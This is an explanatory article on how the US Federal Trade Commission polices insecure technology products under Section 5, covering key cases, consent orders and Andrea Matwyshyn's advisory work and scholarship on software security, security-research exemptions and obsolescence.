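# Andrea Matwyshyn on the Federal Trade Commission and insecure technology products

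## How the FTC came to police data security

Andrea Matwyshyn is a professor of law and engineering policy at Penn State who advised the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2013–14 and 2022–23. Matwyshyn argues that the law should treat insecure technology products as a consumer-protection problem, and that existing agencies, including the FTC, cannot solve it alone.

The FTC is a small federal agency with two jobs, protecting consumers and promoting competition. No federal regulator has explicit authority to set baseline security standards for all the systems that hold Americans' personal data. Congress has passed rules for particular kinds of data, such as medical records, financial records and information about children, and many states have privacy laws of their own. For the rest, the main protection is Section 5 of the FTC Act, a law of 1914, which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices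 in commerce. Isabella Wright and Maia Hamin reviewed two decades of security cases under that law in DFRLab's *“Reasonable” Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases* (2024), and they describe the FTC as, in some sense, the country's cyber regulator of last resort. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.)

### Deception and unfairness

Deception concerns what a company tells its customers. The FTC Act does not define the word, so the agency relies on a policy statement it issued in 1983. Under that policy, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses. The FTC does not need to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone. In security cases, the statement is often a line in a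 privacy policy or an advertisement, such as a promise of "industry-standard" protection.

Unfairness concerns what a company does, whatever it has promised. Here Congress did write down a test, in 15 U.S.C. 45(n), and the FTC must meet all three parts of it:

- The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury themselves.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

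Suppose a company sells a home camera in a box marked "secure", but every unit ships with the same password, which the owner cannot change. Of the two charges, deception is fairly easy to make. A reasonable buyer would take the word "secure" to mean that strangers cannot easily watch the feed. The claim is also material, because people who put a camera in their home care who can see through it.

To show unfairness, the FTC's lawyers would start with the injury. Anyone who learns the password can spy on the family or check when the house is empty. Buyers cannot reasonably avoid this, because they cannot change the password and very few could have tested the camera before buying it. A single password benefits the maker by saving a little money and perhaps some support calls, but letting owners choose their own would cost next to nothing, so the third part of the test also favors the FTC.

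If the box didn't say "secure", the FTC would lose most of its deception charge, although it could still argue that silence about the password misled people. The unfairness charge would be unchanged. If the maker had instead printed a large warning about the password, buyers could have picked another camera, and both charges would be harder to prove. If nobody had broken into a camera, the FTC would have to argue that injury was *likely*, which a company with good lawyers would contest.

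### From investigation to consent order

A case starts with an investigation by FTC staff, usually out of public view. If the staff recommend action, the commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint. As the FTC explains in its announcements, they need only have "reason to believe" that the company has broken or is breaking the law and think a proceeding would be in the public interest. A complaint therefore contains allegations, not findings.

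Most companies settle, and the FTC then publishes the complaint with a proposed consent order, in which the company admits no liability but accepts binding duties, often for 20 years. In a security case, these typically include a comprehensive security program, an outside assessment every two years and an annual certification to the FTC. The public has 30 days to comment before the commissioners vote on a final order. A company that refuses to settle can fight the case before an administrative law judge, the commissioners and then a federal appeals court. The FTC can also sue directly in a federal trial court.

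Public comments can change a proposed FTC settlement. In December 2025 the FTC (2025) invited comments on a proposed settlement with Illuminate Education, a school software company that had suffered a large breach of student data. The Electronic Privacy Information Center objected that loose wording would let Illuminate keep student data for almost any purpose with some link to its services. The FTC replied in June 2026 that it had tightened the order. Illuminate must now delete any data it does not reasonably need to serve schools and publish a schedule for deleting the rest.

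An anonymous commenter complained that Illuminate would pay nothing. The FTC answered that it has no statutory authority to seek civil penalties for violations of Section 5. Congress authorized penalties only for violations of FTC orders and of certain rules and statutes. So a company's first violation of Section 5 generally brings an order, and only a violation of that order brings a fine. In December 2025 the FTC put the maximum at $51,744 per violation, but the total can be much larger. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 to settle charges that it had violated a 2011 order.

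Until 2021, the FTC could also ask federal courts to make a company compensate consumers under a different part of the Act. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. The FTC still has other ways to get money from companies, but the DFRLab researchers call them arduous, and they think the lack of fines may give companies less reason to fix their security before the FTC acts.

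### Wyndham and LabMD

Because nearly everyone settles, courts have rarely had to decide how far Section 5 reaches into data security. The question came before a court when the FTC sued the hotel group Wyndham, after hackers got into its network three times in 2008 and 2009. The DFRLab researchers record that the complaint listed failings including missing firewalls, unpatched servers and unencrypted consumer data. Wyndham asked the court to dismiss the unfairness claim, arguing that the FTC had no authority over security practices and that the company had never had fair notice. Fair notice is the constitutional principle that the government must give people a reasonable chance to know what the law forbids.

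In 2015 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments. It held that poor security can be an unfair practice. It also held that Wyndham was entitled to notice only that its conduct could fall within the statute, so the FTC did not have to spell out in advance which measures the law required. The unfairness test weighs costs and benefits, and the judges thought that a company hackers had already breached twice could see that it might fail that test. They also pointed to a security guide the FTC had published for businesses in 2007, and to its earlier complaints against other companies. They found consent orders much less useful as notice, since companies admit nothing in them. The court did not decide whether Wyndham had broken the law, and Wyndham settled later that year.

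LabMD, a medical testing company, had more success. In 2005 an employee installed a file-sharing program and unintentionally exposed a file with the personal and health information of 9,300 patients. A company called Tiversa obtained the file in 2008 and asked LabMD for payment to fix the weakness. When LabMD declined, Tiversa took the file to the FTC, which issued a complaint for unfairness in 2013. An administrative law judge dismissed the complaint. There was no evidence that anyone other than Tiversa had opened the file, and the judge concluded that the FTC had not shown that the exposure had injured consumers or was likely to. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016. They held that exposing medical information was itself an injury and ordered LabMD to set up a comprehensive security program.

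The Eleventh Circuit struck down the FTC's order against LabMD in 2018 because it was too vague for a court to enforce. The order told LabMD to overhaul its security until it was "reasonable", but did not tell it to stop any specific practice. Together with *Wyndham*, the ruling leaves the FTC in the slightly odd position of being able to charge a company with falling short of a general standard but not being able to simply order the company to meet one.

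The Eleventh Circuit avoided deciding whether a loss of privacy counts as substantial injury when no theft or fraud follows, the question that had divided the judge and the commissioners. The DFRLab researchers see this open question as a potential weak point in the FTC's whole approach. They cite the case against Kochava, a company that sells location data. A judge rejected the FTC's first complaint in 2023 because it failed to show how Kochava's practices could cause substantial injury, and let the case go ahead in February 2024 only after the FTC had listed the possible harms in more detail.

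The FTC changed the text of its orders after *LabMD*. For most of the previous 16 years it had reused language from its 2002 settlement with Microsoft. That language required a company to put someone in charge of security, identify the risks to customer data, design safeguards against them and test those safeguards regularly, but it let the company choose the safeguards. The FTC added requirements over time, including secure design and testing when it began to pursue device makers such as HTC in 2013.

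The DFRLab researchers found the 14 orders from 2019 to 2024 much more specific. Twelve of them require routine penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in. Eight require controls on who can reach data, and six require multifactor authentication, a second proof of identity on top of a password. Nine set a deadline of between 30 and 180 days for getting the program running. Some safeguards target the particular failure in the complaint, such as limits on repeated log-in attempts at Zoom or automatic firmware updates at the router maker D-Link. The FTC also kept the general duty to find and address risks, which seems sensible for an order that may run for 20 years. Nobody has yet tested in an appeals court whether the added detail satisfies the Eleventh Circuit.

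### What "reasonable" security means

No statute lists the security measures that Section 5 requires. The FTC's own complaints are the nearest thing to a list, and Wright and Hamin set out to compile one from them. They began with 306 consumer-protection cases tagged "privacy and security" in the FTC's online library. They kept those that involved a software vulnerability or an outsider's break-in, which ruled out stolen laptops, careless disposal of records and dishonest employees. They also limited the set to cases in which the FTC relied on Section 5 alone, not on the laws on children's or financial data. This left 47 cases between 2002 and 2024. These are only part of the FTC's record on data security, but they show what the agency has done with its general authority.

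Three of the 47 complaints concern a false claim about a specific feature, such as end-to-end encryption. The other 44 all use the word "reasonable" about security, and the same failings recur in them.

| Failing that the FTC alleged | Number of complaints |
|---|---|
| Storing consumer data unencrypted | 20 |
| Leaving commonly known vulnerabilities open | 17 |
| Poor monitoring or control of network access | 14 |
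| Inadequate staff training | 12 |
| No proactive testing or auditing | 11 |
| Weak or easily guessed passwords | 10 |
| Keeping data with no business need | 10 |
| No process for handling outside vulnerability reports | 5 |
| Slow or missing software patches | 5 |
| No multifactor authentication | 3 |

The totals are a little rough, since the DFRLab researchers count 17 complaints about known vulnerabilities but name fewer companies in their notes. The broad pattern is still clear enough, and many of the security failures are basic. Nine complaints involve SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The FTC was already telling companies in 2003 that experts had warned about such attacks since at least 1997, and it was still bringing cases over them two decades later.

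The FTC usually argues that a failing was unreasonable by pointing to what the company should have known. Its lawyers cite public warnings from security experts, common knowledge in the industry or earlier breaches with the same cause. They also cite the price of a fix. In its complaint against TRENDnet, a maker of computing devices, the FTC noted that free software to protect stored log-in details had been available since 2008. The price matters to the third part of the unfairness test, because it is hard to claim that a practice's benefits are worth the injury when avoiding the practice costs nothing. The FTC also cites its own earlier cases. In its 2022 complaint against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, it said that its 2018 case against Uber had already publicized the same mistakes.

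The standard can also change. In four complaints between 2008 and 2011, the FTC faulted companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. Security researchers then found that forced changes did little good. In a 2016 post, the FTC urged companies to rethink them, and it stopped including the charge in its complaints.

Some legal scholars call this body of cases a "common law" of data security. The comparison is useful but limited, because judges made the common law after hearing both sides, whereas the FTC wrote these complaints and most of the companies settled. An order binds only the company that signed it. Other companies read the orders for guidance, and the FTC relies on this because it has typically resolved only a few such cases a year. According to the DFRLab researchers, the division responsible had a few dozen staff as of 2024, and they also had to supervise a growing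 number of long-running orders.

### The cases of 2025 and 2026

The FTC has kept bringing these cases under a new administration, on much the same theory. In January 2025 it accused GoDaddy, a web hosting company with about five million customers, of failing to keep track of its software updates, log security events or separate its shared hosting from less secure systems. Intruders had got into customers' websites several times between 2019 and 2022. GoDaddy had advertised "award-winning security", so the FTC also charged it with deception. The FTC made the order final in May 2025, after the administration had changed.

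The Illuminate case involved the data of 10.1 million students, and the FTC closed it with a final order in June 2026. According to the complaint, a vendor had warned Illuminate about many vulnerabilities almost two years before the breach. Lawyers at the firm Covington write in Inside Privacy's *FTC Announces 10-Year Information Security Consent Orders with Illuminate Education* that the hackers got in with the log-in details of an employee who had left more than three years earlier, and that Illuminate had stored student data in plain text.

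The case closest to Matwyshyn's concern with insecure products is probably the one against Illusory Systems, which trades as Nomad and ran a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains. In December 2025, the FTC alleged that Nomad, which called its services "security-first", had released inadequately tested code in June 2022. Hackers found the flaw within weeks and took $186 million, about $100 million of which consumers never got back. One charge was that Nomad had misrepresented its software development as secure. The other, according to the FTC's analysis of the settlement, was that the way Nomad developed its software was itself unreasonable. The proposed order would also require Nomad to return to consumers any recovered money it still holds, so a settlement can include some repayment even though the FTC cannot impose a fine.

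The FTC has also shown signs of a lighter touch. Inside Privacy points out that the Illuminate and Nomad orders run for 10 years, where long-standing FTC policy had been 20. X Corp., formerly Twitter, has petitioned to have its 2022 order lifted entirely, or at least from the end of 2026. It argues that the people responsible for the old failures have left and that the order costs it millions of dollars for no purpose. The FTC (2026) sought public comment on the petition.

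In September 2026 the commissioners also voted unanimously to withdraw a Biden-era policy statement that had required health and fitness apps to follow federal breach-notification rules (Johnson, 2026, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*). The FTC can still use Section 5, which is separate from those rules, to act against a company that promises prompt notice of a breach and then delays, as it did against Illuminate.

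## Matwyshyn's two periods advising the FTC

In November 2013, FTC chair Edith Ramirez announced that Matwyshyn would become a senior policy advisor on privacy and data security, and that Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney would become chief technologist. Ramirez called Matwyshyn, then an assistant professor at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, "a rising academic star". Matwyshyn had spent four years as a corporate lawyer before becoming an academic, and had testified to Congress earlier in 2013.

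The FTC put Matwyshyn in its Office of Policy Planning, which works on long-term policy. The Bureau of Consumer Protection, a separate part of the agency, investigates companies and brings the security cases. According to her CV, Matwyshyn held the post from December 2013 to August 2014 and advised the commissioners and the career staff of both offices, mainly on corporate data security and privacy. The FTC's announcement gives the same title and starting month, but the end date and the fuller list of duties come only from the CV.

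The FTC's disputes with LabMD and Wyndham were still open at the time. No known public document connects Matwyshyn to either, though an adviser on data security could well have worked on them.

### The robocall contest at DEF CON

Much more is public about Matwyshyn's work with DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas that drew roughly 20,000 people in 2014. Many of them find security flaws for a living. Matwyshyn writes in her CV that she built the FTC's relationship with the conference and jointly led the lawyers behind a contest held under the America COMPETES Act, which lets agencies offer prizes. The details fit only the "Zapping Rachel" contest of August 2014, although her CV doesn't name the contest and she isn't mentioned in the FTC's accounts of it.

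Rachel "from Cardholder Services" was the recorded voice on a notorious series of scam calls. According to the FTC's *Zapping Rachel*, the agency was receiving about 300,000 robocall complaints a month, more than on any other subject. The callers could dial millions of numbers very cheaply over the internet and hide where they were calling from. The FTC wanted better honeypots, banks of phone lines that attract robocalls and record data about them.

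The contest had three phases. In the first, contestants built a honeypot that could detect fake caller IDs or likely robocalls. In the second, they looked for ways to get around an existing honeypot so that it would record nothing. In the third, they used data from a honeypot to write an algorithm that predicted which calls were robocalls. They had two days for each of the last two phases.

Sixty individuals and teams registered, and the FTC received 13 entries. Jon Olawski won the first phase with a honeypot that tested whether the caller was a machine, analyzed a transcript of the call and then rated how likely it was to be a robocall. Jan Volzke won the second with Droid Rachel, which screened out numbers that might belong to a honeypot and placed its robocalls through the Android phones of unsuspecting people. The winner of each phase received $3,133.70, and two runners-up in the third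 received $1,337 each. (The odd amounts are a hacker joke, since 31337 and 1337 are ways of writing "elite".)

The FTC put the winning code for the first and third phases online and called the contest a success. Its evidence is mostly about attention, such as more than 35 news stories and about 4,900 leaflets, stickers and other handouts. It also gained three new partners for its work against robocalls, and some companies were interested in using the winning ideas. It gave no figures on whether the contest reduced robocalls, though that would be a lot to expect from a contest with $12,075 in prizes. At DEF CON the next year, the FTC awarded $25,000 to the makers of RoboKiller, an app that forwards unwanted robocalls to a shared honeypot.

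The FTC also wanted to meet people who might help with its other work. Terrell McSweeny, then an FTC commissioner, went to DEF CON in 2015 with the agency's new chief technologist, according to Public Citizen's *Why the FTC is showing up at hackers’ biggest conferences*. In the abstract for its talk that year, included in Podchaser's *How to Hack Government*, the FTC invited hackers to learn how their research could inform the agency's investigations. McSweeny's speaker biography for her fourth visit, in InfoconDB's *Terrell McSweeny*, gives her view that, without regulation, only enforcement and research can hold companies to account for how they handle data.

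This makes sense because many of the public warnings that FTC lawyers cite against companies come from independent researchers, and the agency has too few staff to take apart many products itself. But in 2014, a researcher who found a flaw could still be sued over how they had found it.

### The copyright exemption for security research

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 forbids people to get around the digital locks on copyrighted works. Congress was mainly worried about piracy, but software is also copyrighted, so the ban applies to the encryption on the software in a car or an insulin pump. A researcher who breaks that encryption to look for flaws can violate the DMCA without pirating anything. The Act has an exception for security testing, but it depends partly on how the researcher later uses the results, so it is hard to know in advance whether a project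 is legal.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office. After leaving the FTC, Matwyshyn took a visiting post at Princeton and represented five computer scientists who sought an exemption: Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Edward Felten, J. Alex Halderman and Nadia Heninger. Bellovin and Felten were former chief technologists of the FTC.

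In *Petition for Proposed Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*, Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014) asked for the right to test any software whose flaws could endanger the public, from pacemakers and smoke alarms to nuclear power plants. They wrote that they had dropped some projects and delayed publishing others because of the DMCA, but admitted that nobody could know the full extent of the harm.

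Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues gave examples in a follow-up filing, *Long Comment Regarding a Proposed Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. 1201*. One of the five wanted to examine a wireless system that government agencies use. A lawyer warned that building tools to extract the software from one vendor's product could violate the DMCA, so the researcher looked only for flaws in the published specifications. The filing also describes a study of voting machines that another member of the group led at the request of Ohio's secretary of state, whose backing removed the legal worry. That team found serious flaws in almost every component it examined, including some that could change an election's result without leaving a trace.

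Matwyshyn testified at the Copyright Office's hearing in May 2015, where the law professor Rebecca Tushnet took detailed notes (*Library of Congress DMCA exemption hearings*, 2015). Matwyshyn said that companies such as Google and Tesla had clear channels for reporting flaws and paid the people who found them, while less sophisticated companies responded with legal threats. She showed officials a letter from the previous month in which lawyers for the lock maker CyberLock invoked the DMCA against a researcher at IOActive, a security firm. An official replied that CyberLock seemed to think the researcher had told it too little. Matwyshyn answered that he had been ready to share the details with its technical staff. She said IOActive's general counsel had told her that such a lawsuit could cost $250,000 even before trial.

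Mark Stanislav of the security company Rapid7 described a case closer to the FTC's concerns. He had tested an internet-connected toy that let parents exchange messages with their children. A stranger could also send messages to the toy and see the child's name, date of birth and picture. The maker accused Stanislav of hacking it and threatened legal action, but eventually fixed the problems.

The officials were more worried about disclosure, because criminals may exploit a flaw if a researcher publishes it before the maker has fixed it. Matwyshyn's side proposed to protect researchers who reported a flaw to the maker before publishing it or at the same time. The proposal would also protect researchers if the maker had failed to follow international standards for handling such reports, which include a prominent "front door" on its website for submitting them.

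An official doubted that this second protection would reassure anyone, since outsiders cannot see how a company handles reports internally. Matwyshyn replied that researchers would only need to check for the front door, and that the company's internal procedures would matter only if a dispute arose later. This seems only a partial answer, because researchers would want to know about that protection before starting. But reporting flaws was hard, and Matwyshyn cited Heninger's attempt to warn 61 companies about one. Only 13 had listed contact details, and 28 sent a human reply.

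In October 2015 the Librarian granted a narrower exemption than Matwyshyn's group had requested. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2015), it allowed good-faith security research on these devices:

- Products designed mainly for individual consumers, and voting machines.
- Cars and other motorized land vehicles.
- Implanted medical devices and their monitoring systems, as long as no patient is using them or will use them.

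Researchers had to acquire the device lawfully, work in a controlled setting and use what they learned mainly to improve safety or security. The Register decided against a specific rule on disclosure because opinions were so divided. She also thought the evidence did not justify including power plants and air traffic control.

The exemption applied only to research that broke no other law, and it named the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Matwyshyn had asked the Copyright Office not to mention the Act. In a letter that June, *Exemptions to Prohibition Against Circumvention of Technological Measures Protecting Copyrighted Works*, Matwyshyn, Bellovin and colleagues (2015) pointed out that federal appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking a contract could be a crime under the Act. They feared that referring to it would bring the same uncertainty into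 copyright law. A researcher who ignored a product's terms of use, for instance, might lose the exemption in one part of the country and keep it in another.

They also argued that agencies that enforce security rules need to know which products are vulnerable, and the letter lists the FTC among those that would benefit from more published research. But the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had public health or safety concerns about the exemption, so the Librarian delayed it by a year for everything except voting machines.

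When the delay ended in October 2016, FTC staff welcomed the exemption as "a big win for security researchers and for consumers", in a post included in the FTC's *Blog Posts Tagged with Data security*. Matwyshyn's website quotes part of that line and describes the exemption as the broadest for security research in the DMCA's history. That was probably true in 2015, since earlier security research exemptions had covered little more than music CDs and video games. Matwyshyn's group shared the win with other petitioners. Another academic petition had requested much the same exemption, while the Electronic Frontier Foundation had petitioned about vehicles and a coalition of patients and researchers about medical devices.

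Felten and Halderman petitioned again in the next round, with different lawyers, and in 2018 the Librarian removed the exemption's limit to certain kinds of device. Rapid7 (2018) explained that researchers could then test software on more classes of computer if they owned the machine or had its owner's permission.

### The second period, 2022–23

Matwyshyn returned to the FTC in May 2022, according to an earlier version of her CV. She had moved to Penn State in 2019 and had also consulted for the FDA on medical device security. As Senior Special Advisor on Law, Technology, and the Digital Economy, she this time advised the Bureau of Consumer Protection, where the FTC's security cases originate. In November 2022 she also began advising on information security and data privacy at the enforcement office of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that protects customers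 of banks and lenders. Both posts ended in 2023.

The CV labels both posts "3109", after the statute that lets agencies hire outside experts for temporary or occasional work. It also labels the CFPB post "SGE", for special government employee, a category for people who expect to work no more than 130 days in a year. The FTC post is labeled "non-SGE", which may mean it took more of her time. She remained a professor at Penn State throughout.

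There is less outside evidence for this period than for the first. Penn State Dickinson Law's *Andrea M. Matwyshyn*, a faculty biography, gives the same titles and years as her website, but it closely follows the website's wording, so it adds little independent support. The CV is the only source for the months and for EnforcerCon, an event that Matwyshyn held with the CFPB's enforcement office in October 2023.

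No known public document links Matwyshyn to a particular FTC case in either period. Her CV lists enforcement matters with the agency's name redacted, so readers cannot tell which, if any, were the FTC's. Her website discloses paid consulting for unnamed federal agencies and none for private companies.

Federal agencies can generally keep internal advice confidential, so the lack of documents is weak evidence about how much influence Matwyshyn had. The FTC's 2022 case against Drizly does not show that her advice changed anything. The FTC brought it the year she returned, and the complaint relied on the sort of publicly known security failings she had long written about, but the agency had been making that argument since at least 2003.

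## Insecure and abandoned products as unfair trade practices

Before she first joined the FTC, Matwyshyn argued that companies could sell dangerous software too easily. She developed this argument in several articles over about a decade, starting with whether a company that knows its software is dangerous has to warn users.

### A duty to warn about code

In *Hidden Engines of Destruction* (2010), Matwyshyn asks how much consumers are entitled to know about how a digital product works and what harm it could do. She distinguishes data, the picture or paragraph on the screen, from code, the software that delivers it. People can see for themselves whether data upsets them, but most cannot judge the risks of code before they run it, and the company behind it knows far more than they do.

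Some of the harms Matwyshyn describes are losses of function, as when copy-protection software on a music CD disables other programs on the computer. Others are security harms, in which criminals steal someone's data or take over their computer to attack others. One of her examples is a job-hunting website that encourages people to upload their résumés even though its operator knows hackers are harvesting them.

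Matwyshyn based her remedy on land law, which requires a shop owner to inspect the premises for customers' safety, warn them about hidden dangers and make repairs promptly. She proposed a similar "reasonable expectation of code safety", with three tiers of duty ranging from labels to outright bans on some code. She thought a duty to warn could exist even if a harmed customer would struggle to put a figure on the damage. She also concluded that forcing companies to give warnings would not violate the First Amendment.

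The comparison with land is helpful but imperfect, because a sign about a rotten floorboard only protects customers, while a detailed warning about an unfixed software flaw also informs criminals. The Copyright Office likewise worried that researchers who publish flaws would inform criminals.

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, has not come much closer to Matwyshyn's position. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, writes that tort law still does not generally hold developers liable for economic losses caused by bad code. Musser also criticizes reformers for focusing on security flaws and ignoring other kinds. Matwyshyn's 2010 proposal largely avoids that criticism because it covered lost functions as well as break-ins.

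The FTC does not have to wait for tort law to change. Matwyshyn's point about hidden code already supports arguments under Section 5 that a seller's silence was deceptive and that buyers could not reasonably avoid the danger. Her point doesn't help the FTC prove that a flaw has injured anyone or is likely to, which is often harder.

### Why security is more than privacy

Matwyshyn (2018) added in *CYBER!* that an insecure product may harm others besides its buyer. She uses the term "reciprocal security vulnerability" for the way weak security in private companies exposes government, and vice versa. Companies and government rely on much the same software, and often on the same contractors.

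Her clearest example is the music CDs that Sony released in 2005 with copy-protection software on them. The software opened a hidden way into any computer that played the CDs, and some people played them at work. Experts estimated that the software compromised more than 500,000 networks, including some at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security. The FTC brought a case over the CDs, and Sony settled it in 2007.

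Security failures in government can also harm companies. In *Cyber Harder* (2018), Matwyshyn describes NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017 and cost FedEx about $300 million. The United States and Britain blamed Russia, but the software reportedly used attack tools stolen from the US National Security Agency.

This is a good reason for governments to care about cheap webcams, which attackers can combine into networks and use to attack a power grid. It is less useful to an FTC lawyer, because the unfairness test requires injury to consumers. A breach at the Pentagon would not satisfy the test unless it also injured consumers.

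Matwyshyn also objects to treating security as a branch of privacy law. She argues that security concerns whether a system can withstand an attack, which outsiders can test, while privacy concerns what a person reasonably expected a company to do with their information, given the company's promises and the context. She gives the example of a researcher who found the controls of several French hydroelectric plants open to the internet. A stranger could have interfered with the plants, even though nobody's personal data was at stake.

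Matwyshyn's definition of security requires a system to defend against "all possible" attackers, which no real product could do. Her legal standard is more realistic because it depends on whether experts could have foreseen the failure and what minimum precautions they would expect. Experts can disagree about both too, so the line between testable security and subjective privacy is probably less sharp than she suggests.

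Other scholars think some insecurity is worth accepting. The law professor Nathan Sales has written that the best number of intrusions is not zero, because preventing them all would cost too much. Matwyshyn replies that this economic reasoning is a poor fit when a single flaw in a car or a pacemaker can kill. Her reply is persuasive for pacemakers but much less so for networked toasters. In either case, the third part of the unfairness test requires the FTC to weigh costs.

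### What Matwyshyn wanted from federal agencies

Matwyshyn was at first cautious about federal rules. In July 2013, a few months before she joined the FTC, she testified at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing on data breaches. Forty-eight states and territories already had laws on notifying people of a breach. She favored a national system in which companies would have to report breaches through the FTC, even without proof that anyone had been harmed, so that regulators and the public could see which companies were careless.

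Matwyshyn did not want Congress to set a national standard for companies' security conduct. The states had learned by experiment what makes a good breach notice, and she thought they should do the same for conduct. If Congress acted too early, it might disrupt other areas of law and hold back responsible innovation. She also wanted enforcement to stay with the states, because the FTC had limited resources.

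David Thaw, another law professor at the hearing, thought Congress should address breach notices and data security together. He said his research had found that notices combined with broad security rules were nearly four times as effective at preventing incidents as notices alone. He also doubted that the states could afford the technical work. Matwyshyn gave no competing figures, and her plan relied on states having enough money and expertise to do that work.

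In *CYBER!* (2018), Matwyshyn called for federal agencies to act against obviously poor security before an attack, not just afterwards. She proposed joint task forces that would pair agencies such as the FTC, the FDA and the Department of Justice to pursue companies that left known flaws unfixed, issued inadequate security notices or made false claims about their products. This was much more than she had asked of the FTC five years earlier, though it doesn't flatly contradict her testimony, since she had opposed a new national standard, not the use of existing powers.

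She also took her concerns to the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the agency that handles dangerous household products, testifying in May 2018 at its hearing on the hazards of internet-connected products (CPSC, 2018). Companies already faced class actions from customers who claimed that connected products were insecure or invaded their privacy, according to Lilley and Jones (2018) in *CPSC Considers Product Cybersecurity*. The FTC's consumer protection staff sent the CPSC their own views a month after the hearing, in *Comments of the Staff of the Federal Trade Commission* (2018).

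The two agencies' roles overlap. A security flaw that lets a hacker turn on an oven while its owner is out is also a fire hazard. In *The Internet of Bodies* (2019), Matwyshyn urged the CPSC to set up a working group and then write safety rules for the software and hardware in body-connected products. She noted that a search of the CPSC's website for "software" found nothing, and a search for "hardware" found one notice about cribs from 1984.

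### Software that can injure people

The Internet of Bodies is Matwyshyn's term for human bodies that rely partly on the internet and related technologies to function. It covers fitness trackers worn on the wrist, pacemakers and digital pills inside the body, and future implants that connect the brain to a computer. Matwyshyn expects these devices to have the same flaws as other connected products. But they can injure people directly, and she predicts that courts, legislators and regulators will find physical injuries much harder to dismiss than lost data. She thinks this will finally bring some legal liability for bad software.

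In August 2017 the FDA warned patients with a certain pacemaker that an attacker might be able to take control of it, and told them to visit a doctor for a software update. It was the FDA's first recall of a device purely over security. Researchers had known for years that such attacks were possible, but the manufacturer had at first denied the problem and sued over the report that exposed it. Poor software can also be dangerous without an attacker. In 2016 a heart procedure stopped for about five minutes because a monitoring computer started a virus scan. The patient survived, and the equipment's maker blamed the hospital for setting it up incorrectly.

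Matwyshyn attributes many such problems to "builder bias", companies' tendency to ship products before securing them. They are in a hurry and often see little profit in security. Some build in passwords that owners cannot change, and some make products they cannot update when a researcher finds a flaw.

She also cites the fitness app Strava, whose online map of users' exercise revealed the location of a military base. She calls this inadequate security, but Strava published the map on purpose and nobody had to break in, so it looks more like a privacy failure under her own definitions. The example still shows how a consumer product can expose the government.

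The FTC's power over these devices depends heavily on how the FDA classifies them. If the FDA calls something a medical device, the FTC is mostly limited to policing false health claims in advertising. If the FDA calls it a lifestyle product, as it generally does with fitness trackers, the FTC becomes the main enforcer on security as well. Matwyshyn (2018), in *The ‘Internet of Bodies’ Is Here. Are Courts and Regulators Ready?*, imagines a vitamin pill containing a sleep tracker, which the FDA might well leave largely to the FTC.

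Matwyshyn reports that the FTC had 1,114 employees in 2018, compared with 17,468 at the FDA. When she raised the issue of its capacity in her newspaper article, an FTC spokeswoman pointed to cases against the makers of video baby monitors and connected toys. Those cases show that the FTC was willing to act, but not that it could keep up with a much larger market.

In 2019, Matwyshyn proposed a "technology practices" group inside the FTC, with a joint FTC–FDA team for body-connected devices. The two agencies had not formally worked together on these devices before, and the joint team would make it harder for a product to escape oversight because each agency thought the other was responsible. She thought the FTC could create the group under its existing powers, but she wanted Congress to let it write rules and impose fines. This plan was more modest than the new regulator she proposed five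 years later.

### Revolv and hidden obsolescence

A connected product can also fail because the company stops supporting it. Matwyshyn argues that buyers cannot compare the real prices of two such products if one will last five years longer and neither company says so. She calls this loss of support "obsolescence through adhesion", after contracts of adhesion, which customers must take or leave as written. The user agreement typically lets the company end support when it likes, and owners cannot easily escape that decision because the product depends on the company's software.

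Her main example is Revolv, a $299 hub that controlled lights, alarms and doors in the home. Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google, bought the business in 2014. Revolv had advertised a lifetime subscription, but in 2016 Nest announced that it would shut down the service the hub relied on, which would make the hub useless.

Matwyshyn suggests in a footnote that undisclosed obsolescence might, in egregious cases, be an unfair practice under Section 5. She doesn't apply the three-part test to the idea, but Revolv is an example of how the argument could be made.

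The injury is fairly easy to establish. Owners lost the use of a $299 product, and the FTC can count modest losses as substantial when they fall on many people. Nest had announced that the hubs would stop working, so the FTC would not need to predict what a hacker might do.

Owners also had little chance to avoid the loss. When they bought the hub, they could not have known that another company would take over the service and close it, and they could not run it themselves. If the box had listed May 2016 as the end of promised support, Nest would have had a much better defense.

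The third part is harder. Running servers costs money, and forcing companies to run them forever would raise prices and discourage start-ups. But the FTC would not have to require that. A company could state a minimum support period at the time of sale or refund customers if it stopped early, and neither seems expensive compared with losing the whole product. On balance, the unfairness case looks reasonable, though a court might be reluctant to punish a business for closing an unprofitable service.

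FTC staff investigated Nest and said in a July 2016 letter that they had been concerned that reasonable consumers would not expect the hubs to become unusable and would suffer substantial, unavoidable injury. They closed the case without recommending action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering full refunds. Matwyshyn's account leaves out the refunds, which make Revolv a weaker example of an egregious case. Still, the staff's reasoning was close to hers, though the letter did not bind the commissioners or settle whether Nest had broken the law.

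FTC staff returned to the subject in November 2024 with a study of 184 connected products, including hearing aids, security cameras and door locks. For 163 of them, or almost 89%, the staff could not find on the manufacturer's product page how long the software would receive updates. They warned that omitting this information might violate the Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, which requires sellers to make the terms of written warranties available before a sale. They also said that a company could violate the FTC Act by misleading people about how long a product would remain usable.

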